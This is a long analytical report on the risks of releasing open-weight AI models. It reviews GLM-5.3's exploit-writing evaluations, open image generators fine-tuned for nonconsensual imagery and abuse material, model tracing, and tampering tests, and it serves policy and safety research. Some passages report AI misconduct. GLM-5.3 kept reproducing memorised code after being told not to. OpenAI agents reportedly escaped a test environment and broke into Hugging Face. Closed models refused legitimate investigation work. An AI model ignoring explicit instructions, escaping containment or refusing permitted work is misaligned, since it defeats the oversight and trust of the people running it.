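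Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 in October, and the first result was badly wrong, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news article. The model scored 0.61 points out of 16, far below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute checked its records and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that runs and grades an attack, so any working attack it had written in those tasks earned no points.

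The institute changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, then tested both models again. GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. GLM-5.3 got as far as running code of its choice on seven of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.2 did so on none. Running the whole test on GLM-5.3 cost about $680.

The institute changed all three settings at once, so it does not know which one mattered. The first result was suspicious because a new model rarely does so much worse than its predecessor. A mistake that cut the score by a third, instead of by more than 90%, might have gone unnoticed.

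The corrected score is close to Z.ai's own figure of about 8.70. CAISI got about 9.8, but it counted the best of three tries at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one. So Z.ai seems to have measured this ability accurately, and the concern about the release is how it used the measurement.

ExploitBench's tasks are easier than attacking a real browser. The benchmark runs Chrome's JavaScript engine by itself, without the protections that normally surround it. It also uses publicly known flaws, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them, or even working attacks.

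### Real browsers and simulated networks

In its October experiment with Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on complete browsers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. A person only had to visit a web page for the attack to read a file from their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

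Those figures leave out most of the work. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox project, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, and about the same on Chrome without success. The model also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the normal protections in the most recent Firefox versions. Even so, the result is more worrying than a high benchmark score, because it involved a browser that around 200 million people use.

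Irregular, the company that had tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, tested GLM-5.3 on longer operations using 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a network and recover from mistakes. It completed three of the attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, but the difference is large enough to suggest that GLM-5.3 is further behind on long operations than on building a single attack.

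Irregular also found the model cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which researchers added flaws to open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code that the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined. Using memorised code broke no rules in that test, but in separate tests the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach correct answers after Irregular had explicitly told it not to.

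Memorised code could inflate scores on this kind of test in particular, because a model that remembers the original can spot an added flaw as a difference. Memory gives no such clue to a flaw that has been in real software for years, since the remembered version contains it too. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code as well. Memorisation matters less in the 13 simulated attacks, where a model has to reach its target to succeed.

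| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3's result | Comparison | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Known flaws in part of Chrome | About 9.8 of 16 | Four months behind US models overall | Counts the best of three tries |
| Anthropic | Working browser exploits | 50 in 410 attempts | 56 for Claude Mythos Preview | The tester is a competitor |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Known flaws in part of Chrome | 8.34 of 16 | 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8 | One try per task |
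| Irregular | 13 simulated network attacks | 3 completed | 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra, on a different set | Few scenarios |
| Epoch AI | Complete browsers | All six Firefox versions | No success on Chrome | Expensive preparation by experts |

Anthropic also found that the released model's safeguards were weak. It concluded that this significantly increases the hacking ability available to malicious actors, although it expects defenders to benefit too.

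Anthropic competes with Z.ai and restricts access to its own strongest hacking models, so it gains if governments and customers see unrestricted release as reckless. Anthropic's capability result is still credible, because CAISI and the Japanese institute, which do not sell models, also found a large improvement. The conclusion about malicious actors is harder to support with tests alone, because it depends on how many attackers use GLM-5.3 and how much better they do with it than with the tools they already had.

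### No serious attack traced to the model

Nathan Lambert, who defends open-weight models in his newsletter *Interconnects*, objected that GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. That still seems true in early December 2026. His objection deserves an answer because the warnings were strong. On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that open models with this level of skill would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". If he is right, the effect should eventually be visible outside a laboratory.

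How much the absence shows depends on how likely an attack is to become public and be traced to the model. Suppose attackers have used GLM-5.3 in k serious attacks, and each one has a probability q of being publicly attributed to it by now. If the attacks are independent:

Chance of seeing no attribution = (1 − q)^k

If q is 50%, the chance of seeing none of five attacks is only 3%, so Lambert's evidence would be strong. If q is 2%, the chance of seeing none of 20 attacks is 67%, and it would take about 150 attacks to bring that chance down to 5%. These values of q are invented, but the true value is probably closer to 2%.

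One reason is that attacks take time to prepare and detect. Epoch AI's experts had to build and test a good deal before their attacks became cheap, and criminals would also need time to set up the model and find targets. A victim may then take weeks or months to notice a break-in and longer to investigate it. Lambert himself had argued earlier, according to a summary by 4o4-ai, that people who download a model's weights can't use it to full effect without the computing and tools to run it. That is a fair reason to expect less harm, but also to expect it later, which makes one quiet month less reassuring.

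Identifying the model behind an attack is difficult even for a victim with good records. Hugging Face had detailed logs of its break-in but could not tell at first which model was responsible. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a test environment. Outsiders have even fewer clues when a criminal runs a model privately, because no provider has a user account or a record of the conversation.

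In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects privately run models to let criminals manage teams of hacking agents at several stages of an attack. Saxe cites cases Anthropic documented of people using AI this way. Anthropic could investigate these cases because they involved its own models. If the same people switched to GLM-5.3 on their own machines, the number of publicly documented cases might fall while the number of attacks rose.

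Hosted copies of an open model may not be much easier to monitor. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through several providers, including Z.ai, and none refused or blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but they say their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attack.

Some evidence suggests that attackers use open AI tools, but it doesn't implicate GLM-5.3. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. GLM-5.3's weights were not yet public then, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model. The Japanese institute also mentions a reported case of attackers installing an open-weight model on hijacked cloud computers.

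Lambert's point counts against the most dramatic predictions. If GLM-5.3 had caused a sudden wave of successful attacks, security companies would probably have noticed, even if they could not name the model. The point is much weaker evidence against a gradual increase, or against a few serious intrusions that nobody has found. Researchers could try to detect those by putting deliberately vulnerable computers online and recording how soon after each published security fix somebody attacks the flaw it repairs. If that interval became much shorter after August, it would suggest that AI was helping attackers, though other models might be responsible.

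### Use by defenders

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as useful to defenders and reported finding 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. The number is impressive but hard to interpret, because news reports differ on how severe the flaws were and which models found them. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high severity, while Axios reports that over 1,000 were critical or high. Axios also credits Z.ai's GLM models as a group, rather than GLM-5.3 alone.

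Z.ai's count of 2,436 flaws would be more informative if the company also reported how many the software's maintainers had confirmed and fixed. noze cites the CyberGym paper, in which people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new flaws. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* calls Z.ai's flaws "verified", so they should be much more reliable than raw crashes, but verification by the finder doesn't show that they have been fixed.

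These discoveries also provide little evidence about the value of publishing weights. Z.ai and its partners found the flaws before the weights came out, and Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers as a service. Closed models can provide the same benefit, as Mythos Preview did under Anthropic's restricted release. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in is better evidence for open weights, because closed models had refused the work.

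The Firefox experiment also helped defenders. Ament and colleagues told Mozilla about the unpublished flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in the Firefox version released on October 27. GLM-5.3 clearly led to safer software in this case, although the same work showed that the model could attack Firefox before the fix. The researchers do not conclude whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall, and the other evidence is too limited to settle it.

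### What would make a staged release a test

A staged release is a test only if some result could stop it. Z.ai knew on August 14 that GLM-5.3 had more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench, and it had already said roughly when it would release the weights. It named no finding that would change that plan. The two weeks before Z.ai published the weights may have given its partners a useful head start, but the decision to publish is not evidence that the model was safe.

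Z.ai could have announced the terms of the review along with the model. The right-hand column below gives invented examples.

| Term | What Z.ai made public | What it could have committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Benchmark scores, with no limit | With refusals removed, the model runs its own code on fewer than five of ExploitBench's 41 flaws |
| Duration | About two weeks | Until testers finish the listed tests and maintainers have had 60 days to fix the flaws |
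| Decision | Z.ai's own | A named panel with a majority from outside the company |
| Stopping | No stated condition | If the model fails, it stays behind an interface until the panel agrees to a new review |

GLM-5.3 would have failed this criterion, since it ran its own code on seven flaws when the Japanese institute gave it one try at each. But it would have passed easily on the institute's first run, where it scored 0.61 points, so a numerical limit is not enough. The terms should require testers to show that their set-up works, for example by reproducing a known score for an older model and checking that the new one submits its answers. They should also fix the number of tries and the budget, because a model is more likely to exceed a limit of five successes with a hundred tries at each flaw than with one.

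Two weeks would have been long enough for some of these tests. The Japanese institute's full run on GLM-5.3 took about 74 hours of recorded running time. If Z.ai had given CAISI and other outside testers access on August 14, and their tests had been ready, they could probably have reported ExploitBench results before the weights were public. Fixing software takes longer, so a developer that wants to give defenders a head start should base its length on how long defenders need to make fixes.

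What the developer can learn about misuse depends on who takes part. Selected security companies can measure what a model can do and report flaws, but they are unlikely to use it for crime, so two weeks without misuse by these partners doesn't show how criminals would behave. If the developer next offers the model to many more customers through its own service, it can check its records for attempted attacks, but it will still miss people who are waiting for a copy they can run privately.

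The developer also needs a plan in case a rival publishes a similar model first. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so withholding GLM-5.3's weights might have kept this level of hacking ability out of private hands for only a little over two months. That delay would have been more useful for a browser that updates every week than for a hospital that takes eight months to install fixes. Withholding the weights would also have denied GLM-5.3 to security teams that must keep their data on their own machines. A panel could reasonably decide either way, but it should say in advance how much a rival's release would count. Otherwise, the developer can use the possibility of one to excuse any result.

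## Image generators and harm observed after release

For several years, researchers have documented people fine-tuning open-weight image generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and to make child sexual abuse material. By contrast, nobody has publicly traced a serious cyberattack to GLM-5.3. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from image generators considerable in early 2024, and later studies have measured how widely the altered models spread. Those studies also show what can and can't be learned about a model's use once its weights are public.

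### Counting the altered models

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models rather than images. They generated no images, for ethical reasons, and relied on the names, tags, descriptions and download figures of models that were public by December 2024.

One study began with every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image generators. Nearly all of these models were meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. There were 34,439 of them, downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Not all of the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

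The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of two open-weight model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They labelled each one by hand and found about 2,080 made to depict identifiable people. Of these, 96% depicted women, and nothing suggested that the people had consented.

About 80% of the "Celebrity" models were LoRA adapters, small add-ons that alter a model's output without changing its original weights. People can make them on consumer hardware with little expertise, and the files are easy to share.

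Downloads are a poor measure of harm, because one download can lead to thousands of images or none. Makers tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy" and under 1% with more explicit terms. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that many makers hid their models' purpose because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. That is plausible, but the share of models that people used for sexual images is unknown. The count also leaves out models shared privately.

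### Counting the abuse material

The main figures on child sexual abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity legally permitted to view such material in order to get it removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that in 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of abuse. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 14%. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts the reports in which analysts found such material, rather than individual images and videos.

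| What the foundation counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | About 7,040 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Still images | About 7,030 | About 4,500 | Down about a third |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |

The approximate figures are inferred from the published ones. The problem grew slightly, grew enormously or shrank, depending on the unit counted. The move to video is too large to be explained by how the material was counted. The rise in reports suggests that the material is also appearing in more places, with fewer items in each.

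The number of still images has since risen again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the foundation found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures exclude videos, so they are not comparable with the total of 8,029.

The true total is probably much higher than any of these counts, because analysts cannot monitor encrypted networks or private computers and do not always recognise AI-generated images. Such images are often indistinguishable from photographs, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, and sometimes analysts can identify one only because they know the victim and know that the event never happened.

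### Tying the harm to open-weight models

Some of the evidence comes from adapter and image files. An adapter works only with the model it was made for or a closely related one, so the base model can usually be identified from a published adapter. Images can also contain metadata that lists the model, software and adapters used to produce them.

The Internet Watch Foundation reports that offenders, in their own discussions, prefer models they can run offline and without moderation, and warn each other that cloud services could identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use cloud services to make abuse images. In December 2025, analysts found 202 customised models on one dark-web forum, some of them trained on images of known victims. The discussions are unusually direct evidence of why offenders choose open models, because the features that attract them come with having a private copy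 of the weights.

Uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. By December, 44.3% of Flux adapters on the site were meant to depict identifiable people. Better tutorials or growth in the site's membership could explain part of the increase, but Flux probably added to the harm even though Stable Diffusion was already available. A developer applying the relative rule would therefore need to compare a new model with existing ones on how easily people can adapt it, as well as on image quality.

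An individual image often can't be traced to the model that made it. Anyone can strip out the hidden data, and a person who makes a fake with an app may not know which model the app uses. Victims are even less likely to know. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* describes 420 reports from British children in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may come from ordinary photo editing.

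Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They cite the Internet Watch Foundation and Hawkins and colleagues, so their statement does not independently confirm what those sources found. The foundation does not break down its totals by model, so the share of the 8,029 items made with open-weight models is unknown.

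The evidence of marginal risk is still stronger here than for biology or hacking, where researchers have to estimate whether someone with a model could finish a long and difficult task. An image generator's output is itself the harm, and the victims are real. The baseline is also clearer, since making a convincing fake in Photoshop took skill and time, and closed services filter many of these requests. The number of images people would have made anyway with other tools is unknown. It affects the size of the marginal risk but is very unlikely to reduce it to nothing.

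### Identifying a variant and its parent

Several methods could help investigators trace an altered model to its source. One of them, model heritage inference, compares models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a variant stays much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree from weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently.

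The relationship is especially clear when someone has merged a LoRA adapter into its base model:

W′ = W + BA

W is one table of the base model's weights, W′ is the same table in the variant, and B and A are the two thin tables that make up the adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a B with 16 columns and an A with 16 rows together hold only about 131,000. When an investigator subtracts the right parent from the variant, the remainder has the simple structure of BA, which it lacks if the subtracted model is unrelated.

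Further training, merging several models or rounding the weights to save memory can obscure the relationship between a variant's weights and those of its base model. A model trained only to imitate another's answers need not share any of its weights. Comparing weights also requires a copy of the variant, which investigators will not have if an offender keeps it private. The method could be more useful for public models. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that undocumented base models and scattered registries are the main obstacles to tracing lineage, and comparing weights does not depend on documentation.

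A developer can also mark a model before release. Some marks change how the software chooses each word or pixel, and a user who controls the software can switch them off. More durable marks are part of the weights, either as an unusual response to a secret input or as a faint pattern across the parameters. The developer can later check a suspect model for either one. A stronger mark is harder to remove but easier to notice, and it may affect the model's output. A mark that survives identifies only the model, because everyone who downloaded the same file has the same mark.

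With proof of training, a developer keeps a cryptographic record showing that a model went through a particular training process. Others can check the record without seeing the private details. This helps an honest company show where its model came from, but someone making abusive images has no reason to keep such a record.

### Hosting platforms

Platforms can act on models before they spread. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to generate child sexual abuse material, and removing about five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there that were meant to produce photorealistic depictions of children, which suggests that the site's ban worked.

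The rules protecting adults were weaker at the time of the study. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models made to depict them without consent, so a maker could upload such a model as long as the sample pictures were acceptable. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people shown, but the researchers found almost 200 such models there.

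Casper and colleagues note that platforms struggle to find models that break their rules, and checking every upload is difficult on a site with over a million models. Banning prolific uploaders could help. One account had uploaded 975 of Civitai's "Celebrity" models, and the roughly 1,400 accounts with more than one model had uploaded 96% of the total. But banned users can open new accounts or move to another site.

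### How use restrictions disappear

Some developers use licences to forbid harmful uses. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that Responsible AI Licences, for example, are meant to pass their restrictions on to every modified version. In practice, the licence information listed for modified versions often omits these restrictions.

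In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model on Hugging Face to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub, and compared the licence labels at each step. Licences written for AI models often restrict use. Applications kept these licences in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application, and had a permissive licence in 77.9% of those steps. Of 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped the model's restrictions.

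*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found that 25.9% of fine-tuned models had no licence, compared with 10.2% of the models they came from. In 8% of cases, the person who fine-tuned the model had replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one, perhaps believing that fine-tuning had produced an independent model. Licence restrictions therefore become less common when people modify models, and mostly disappear when people build models into applications.

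Jewitt and colleagues studied licence labels rather than legal rights, and the original terms still apply when a label is missing. Their sample also covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Losing the label probably matters little for deliberate abuse, since an offender would ignore the licence anyway. It matters more to honest developers, who may never learn that a use is forbidden. Many popular models had no use restrictions in the first place. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models use permissive licences, which leave little room for limits on use.

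### Incident reports and NIST's findings

Incident reports can reveal harm without anyone having to find the model. A victim, analyst or company describes what happened, and others look for patterns across many cases. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) draws on three workshops and 87 papers to explain why this often works badly for AI. Incident databases use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. They can also miss harm spread across thousands of people, none of whom notices it individually.

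Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of capturing the downstream effects of open-weight models as a known barrier to good monitoring. They also found that many organisations do not check for violations of their terms of service. One workshop participant gave the example of people fine-tuning models to produce child sexual abuse material. The NIST report catalogues these problems for others to work on but does not provide a method for solving them.

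The Internet Watch Foundation avoids some of these problems because it has trained analysts, a legal definition of the material it counts and permission to examine that material. No comparable body seems to exist for scams or cyberattacks that involve open-weight models.

### When waiting for cases is not acceptable

Analysts can follow abusive imagery because it is common. The same approach would fail for a pandemic. Righetti estimated that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by an individual or very small group from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance of ten years without one would be:

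At 0.15% a year: (1 − 0.0015)¹⁰ ≈ 98.5%

At 1.0% a year: (1 − 0.01)¹⁰ ≈ 90.4%

Ten years without an epidemic would be likely whether or not the risk had risen, so they would be very weak evidence either way. An epidemic would provide clearer evidence, but by then it could have killed millions of people.

Researchers can still count what comes before the harm, as Hawkins and colleagues did when they counted models instead of images. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a rapidly growing group of people who remove the safeguards from language models and republish them, and traces the altered models from Hugging Face to applications on GitHub. Researchers could regularly test the most downloaded of these models for dangerous biology and hacking skills, and search for variants trained further in those subjects. The results would show what an attacker could download without having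 to tamper with a model, though not who intends to cause harm. Heritage inference could then identify which releases the most dangerous variants came from.

The rate at which people misuse image generators does not predict how often they would misuse models in biology. A model is all someone needs to make sexual images, but starting an epidemic also takes materials and laboratory skill, and far fewer people want to do it. Still, people adapted Flux quickly, which is a reason to expect altered versions of any popular model soon after release. A developer therefore has to embed any identifying marks before publishing the weights, and should decide in advance which findings about the model's variants would stop it from releasing a more capable successor.

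## What developers report and what research is planned

Few developers of open-weight models report testing what other people could turn their models into. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of models released from January 2025 to April 2026. They argue that evaluation practices designed mostly for closed-weight models miss risks specific to open ones, and they propose "proportional evaluation" approaches. They found that only one family fulfilled all of approaches PE1 to PE4, and that most fulfilled none.

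The exception is probably gpt-oss. In an earlier search, Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the RAND review, and other colleagues found that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. It covered models up to October 2025, so the exception could be a later model.

### What the technical reports contain

Casper and colleagues examined a smaller group in more detail. Of the organisations that had released a general-purpose language model in 2025, they took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face and read the documentation for each one's most popular model. They also read the documentation for six image and video generators, most of them common tools for making deepfakes.

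| Safety measure | Language models that mention it (of 10) | Image and video generators that mention it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data | 6 | 2 |
| Training for tamper resistance | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering tests | 1 (gpt-oss) | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to trace the model | 0 | 0 |

Even the count of six in the first row overstates how much developers reported. Alibaba and Google each wrote one to three sentences on the subject, and only IBM gave it its own section. Some of the descriptions concern later safety training rather than filtering of the main training data. The nearly empty column for image generators is more troubling, because their harms are the best documented.

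A developer may have run a test that its public report omits. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this and offer three possible explanations: developers aren't using these methods, they use them without writing about them, or the methods don't yet work well enough to use. But a hosting site, a government or a rival developer that needs a baseline can't use an unpublished result, so for everyone outside the company the effect is much the same as if the test had been skipped.

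A mention doesn't prove much either. The first row includes OpenAI's paragraph about filtering, although the filter seems to have had little effect on what gpt-oss could do in biology.

Both counts also treat every model alike. Some of the ten language models are popular because they are small and cheap to run, and these may not need an expensive test of worst-case misuse. The RAND review ends before the release of GLM-5.2, Inkling, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it can't show whether developers have improved since. Thinking Machines and Z.ai gave only sparse accounts of their pre-release reviews, which is not encouraging.

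### Sixteen problems, five questions

If the methods are the main limitation, more disclosure will not be enough. Casper and colleagues describe sixteen open technical problems in five areas, each corresponding to a question a developer would want to answer before publishing weights.

| Question for the release decision | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Can we keep the dangerous ability out of the model? | 1. Which kinds of harm data filtering works for<br>2. How to filter across languages, media and larger models<br>3. Whether dangerous abilities emerge from harmless data |
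| Will the model's safeguards last? | 4. Removing knowledge so that it stays removed<br>5. Teaching a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects<br>6. Stopping a model from using harmful information that it looks up |
| What is the worst version somebody could make? | 7. Common tampering tests<br>8. Which modifications to test<br>9. How to find the most effective attacks and defences systematically<br>10. How to evaluate thousands of models |
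| Can we widen access and still be able to stop? | 11. Whether users can steal the withheld part of a model<br>12. How to make partly withheld models cheaper and faster<br>13. Whether special hardware or encryption could control who runs a model |
| Will anyone be able to trace what happens afterwards? | 14. Marks that survive modification<br>15. Identifying a variant's parents on a large scale<br>16. Practical proof of how a developer trained a model |

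The third problem could undermine solutions to the first two, because a model might learn something dangerous by combining information from documents that a filter correctly approved. The developer might discover this only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

The fourth group covers ways of sharing a model without publishing it. In a split deployment, the user's machine runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest, so the developer can still cut off access. Nobody knows how much of a large model the developer must withhold to stop an attacker from reconstructing the missing part. Split deployment is also slow, because the user's machine has to contact the server for each token the model generates. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer would take 50 seconds longer.

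Another option is to publish a model in encrypted form, so that it accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b is over a thousand times larger. Casper and colleagues expect this approach, and a related one that ties a model to particular chips, to be useful only in niche applications, so problem 13 is the easiest of the sixteen to postpone. The third group is the most urgent because developers are already publishing capable models, and without worst-case tests they can't tell which safeguards are worth improving.

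### Common tampering tests

TamperBench and the Safety Gap Toolkit are early attempts at a shared test. Casper and colleagues say neither fully deals with how much results depend on the attacker's settings, how varied attacks can be, or how many different units researchers use to measure an attacker's effort. They also warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in a weak evaluation.

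A good solution would use a fixed set of attacks and a fixed budget, count the worst result, and have someone other than the developer run the test. Some of the attacks should stay secret, or developers would learn to defend against the published list.

The tampering itself would be cheap. TamperBench ran 40 trials of each of nine attacks, or 360 per model. If each trial cost $26, roughly the price of a long fine-tuning run on a model with 7 billion parameters, the total would be about $9,400. A model ten times as large would cost about $94,000 if each attack used the same amount of training.

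Measuring what the altered copies can do could cost more. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated company network cost about $460 with GLM-5.2, so giving 360 altered copies of a similar model ten attempts each would cost about $166,000. A sensible tester would use cheap question tests to find the handful of most dangerous copies and run the expensive test only on those. Either cost is small for a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, but not for a university laboratory.

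### Which modifications to test

Most research on tamper resistance has looked at fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues say that worst-case tests should cover the full range of changes someone could make to a model, and list eight.

| Modification | What it involves | Whom it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training the model further | Attackers, and users who damage safeguards by accident |
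| Steering | Altering internal activity while the model runs | Attackers who want to avoid the cost of training |
| Model editing | Changing selected weights to alter a fact or behaviour | Attackers with technical skill |
| Pruning | Deleting parts of the network | Users saving memory, and attackers |
| Quantization | Rounding the weights so that they take up less memory | Ordinary users with limited hardware |
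| Distillation | Training another model to imitate this one | Well-equipped attackers and commercial rivals |
| Merging | Combining the weights of several models | Hobbyists, and attackers |
| Backdoor insertion | Planting behaviour that a secret input sets off | People who download the altered copy |

A developer can use its threat model to shorten the list of tests. Someone who plants a backdoor usually wants to harm the people who use the altered model, so a developer estimating how much its model would help a bioterrorist can leave out the backdoor test. Quantization is worth testing even if no attacker is interested in it, because many honest users will quantize a large model to fit it on their machines.

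Attackers can also combine methods. With eight modification methods, there are 64 ways to use either one alone or two different ones in sequence. Testing all 64 on a model with 7 billion parameters, with 40 trials each at $26 a trial, would cost about $67,000. Adding every sequence of three different methods would raise the cost to $416,000, and new methods would keep appearing.

Casper and colleagues suggest comparing a large number of attacks and defences in a standard way to learn which tests are redundant. For instance, if pruning never recovered more of a model's dangerous abilities than fine-tuning did, testers could drop pruning. The comparison would take a lot of work once but would reduce the work needed for every later test. Fine-tuning has served well as a stand-in for prompting attacks, which is some reason to expect this approach to work, though a shortcut that works for one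 family of models could fail for the next.

Outside testers can't make most of these changes through an API. Tse and colleagues therefore call for auditors to have full access to a model's weights and internal states. A developer that wants such an audit before release has to trust the auditor to keep the weights secure, but this is a smaller risk than publishing them untested.

### Evaluating thousands of variants

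Hugging Face hosts over a million models, and people add more every day. Running the 360-trial test on a million small models would cost over $9 billion, so a workable system would need a cheap first stage. To illustrate with invented figures, if an automatic check cost $1 per model and selected one model in a thousand for the full test, the total would fall to about $10 million, including $1 million for the check.

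The saving depends on the first stage catching the right models. A check for missing refusals would flag thousands of harmless variants and could miss one that somebody had quietly trained on virology. Tracing variants to their parent models would help, because testers could then examine one model from each group of near-identical copies. But current tracing methods would need millions of comparisons to cover a whole platform.

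How many models to test depends on what the tester wants to know. A random sample of 1,000 models, chosen in proportion to their downloads, would be enough to estimate the share of downloads that goes to dangerous variants to within about three percentage points. Testing them would cost roughly $9 million with the full test and far less with a simpler one. A sample would be nearly useless for finding a single very dangerous model that few people have downloaded. Hosting sites and governments need both kinds of information, and estimating the share of downloads is affordable now.

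### Who is doing the work

Casper and colleagues say private companies have little incentive to pay for this research. They call work on safeguards a high-risk investment with limited reward, because any safeguard built into the weights will resist only limited tampering. Customers are also unlikely to pay extra for a model that is harder for others to misuse.

Public bodies do part of the work. Four of the agenda's 22 authors are from AISI, whose staff also helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 to encourage public and private investment in safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document. For open-weight models, it gives priority to worst-case testing, data filtering, durable removal of dangerous abilities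 and tracing models in circulation. It also includes society's resilience to misuse, on the grounds that prevention can't be relied on once the weights are public.

These priorities closely match Casper and colleagues' agenda, but shared authorship makes the agreement weaker evidence. Casper was a lead writer of the consensus and also co-wrote the agenda and the RAND review. Another lead writer, Oskar Galeev, co-wrote Tse and colleagues' framework, and Brian Tse sat on the steering committee. The contributors, all acting in a personal capacity, include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba. None are from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which made several of the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

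A lack of research is not always the main obstacle. The consensus describes the science of preventing image-based abuse as comparatively mature, but says that limited standardisation and adoption, along with safeguards that people can easily remove, hold prevention back. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers still use legal terms or technical obstacles that discourage good-faith safety testing. Those companies could remove them with almost no effort.

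### Openness as a source of evidence

Supporters of open models argue that publishing weights is the best way to get much of the missing evidence. The proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI safety, take this position (François et al., 2025). Microsoft (2026) argues similarly in an open letter that a broad community can examine open models, find their weaknesses and build safeguards, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

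The history of the field gives them considerable support. Independent researchers had TAR's weights, so they could show that it was weaker than its inventors had reported. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that among the studies it assessed that fine-tuned models or examined their internals, most needed access to weights. Researchers who used closed models did almost nothing but prompt them.

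Microsoft compares open models to open-source software. Most users of a flawed program want the fix, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it does not. Public scrutiny of a released model therefore helps mainly with decisions about the next one. It works well for general lessons, such as how easily fine-tuning removes refusals, but much less well for a new model with an ability that no earlier open model had. According to Casper and colleagues' comparison of earlier overviews, the convening's proceedings, by François and colleagues, cover training data and tamper-resistant training but not tampering tests, staged release or provenance.

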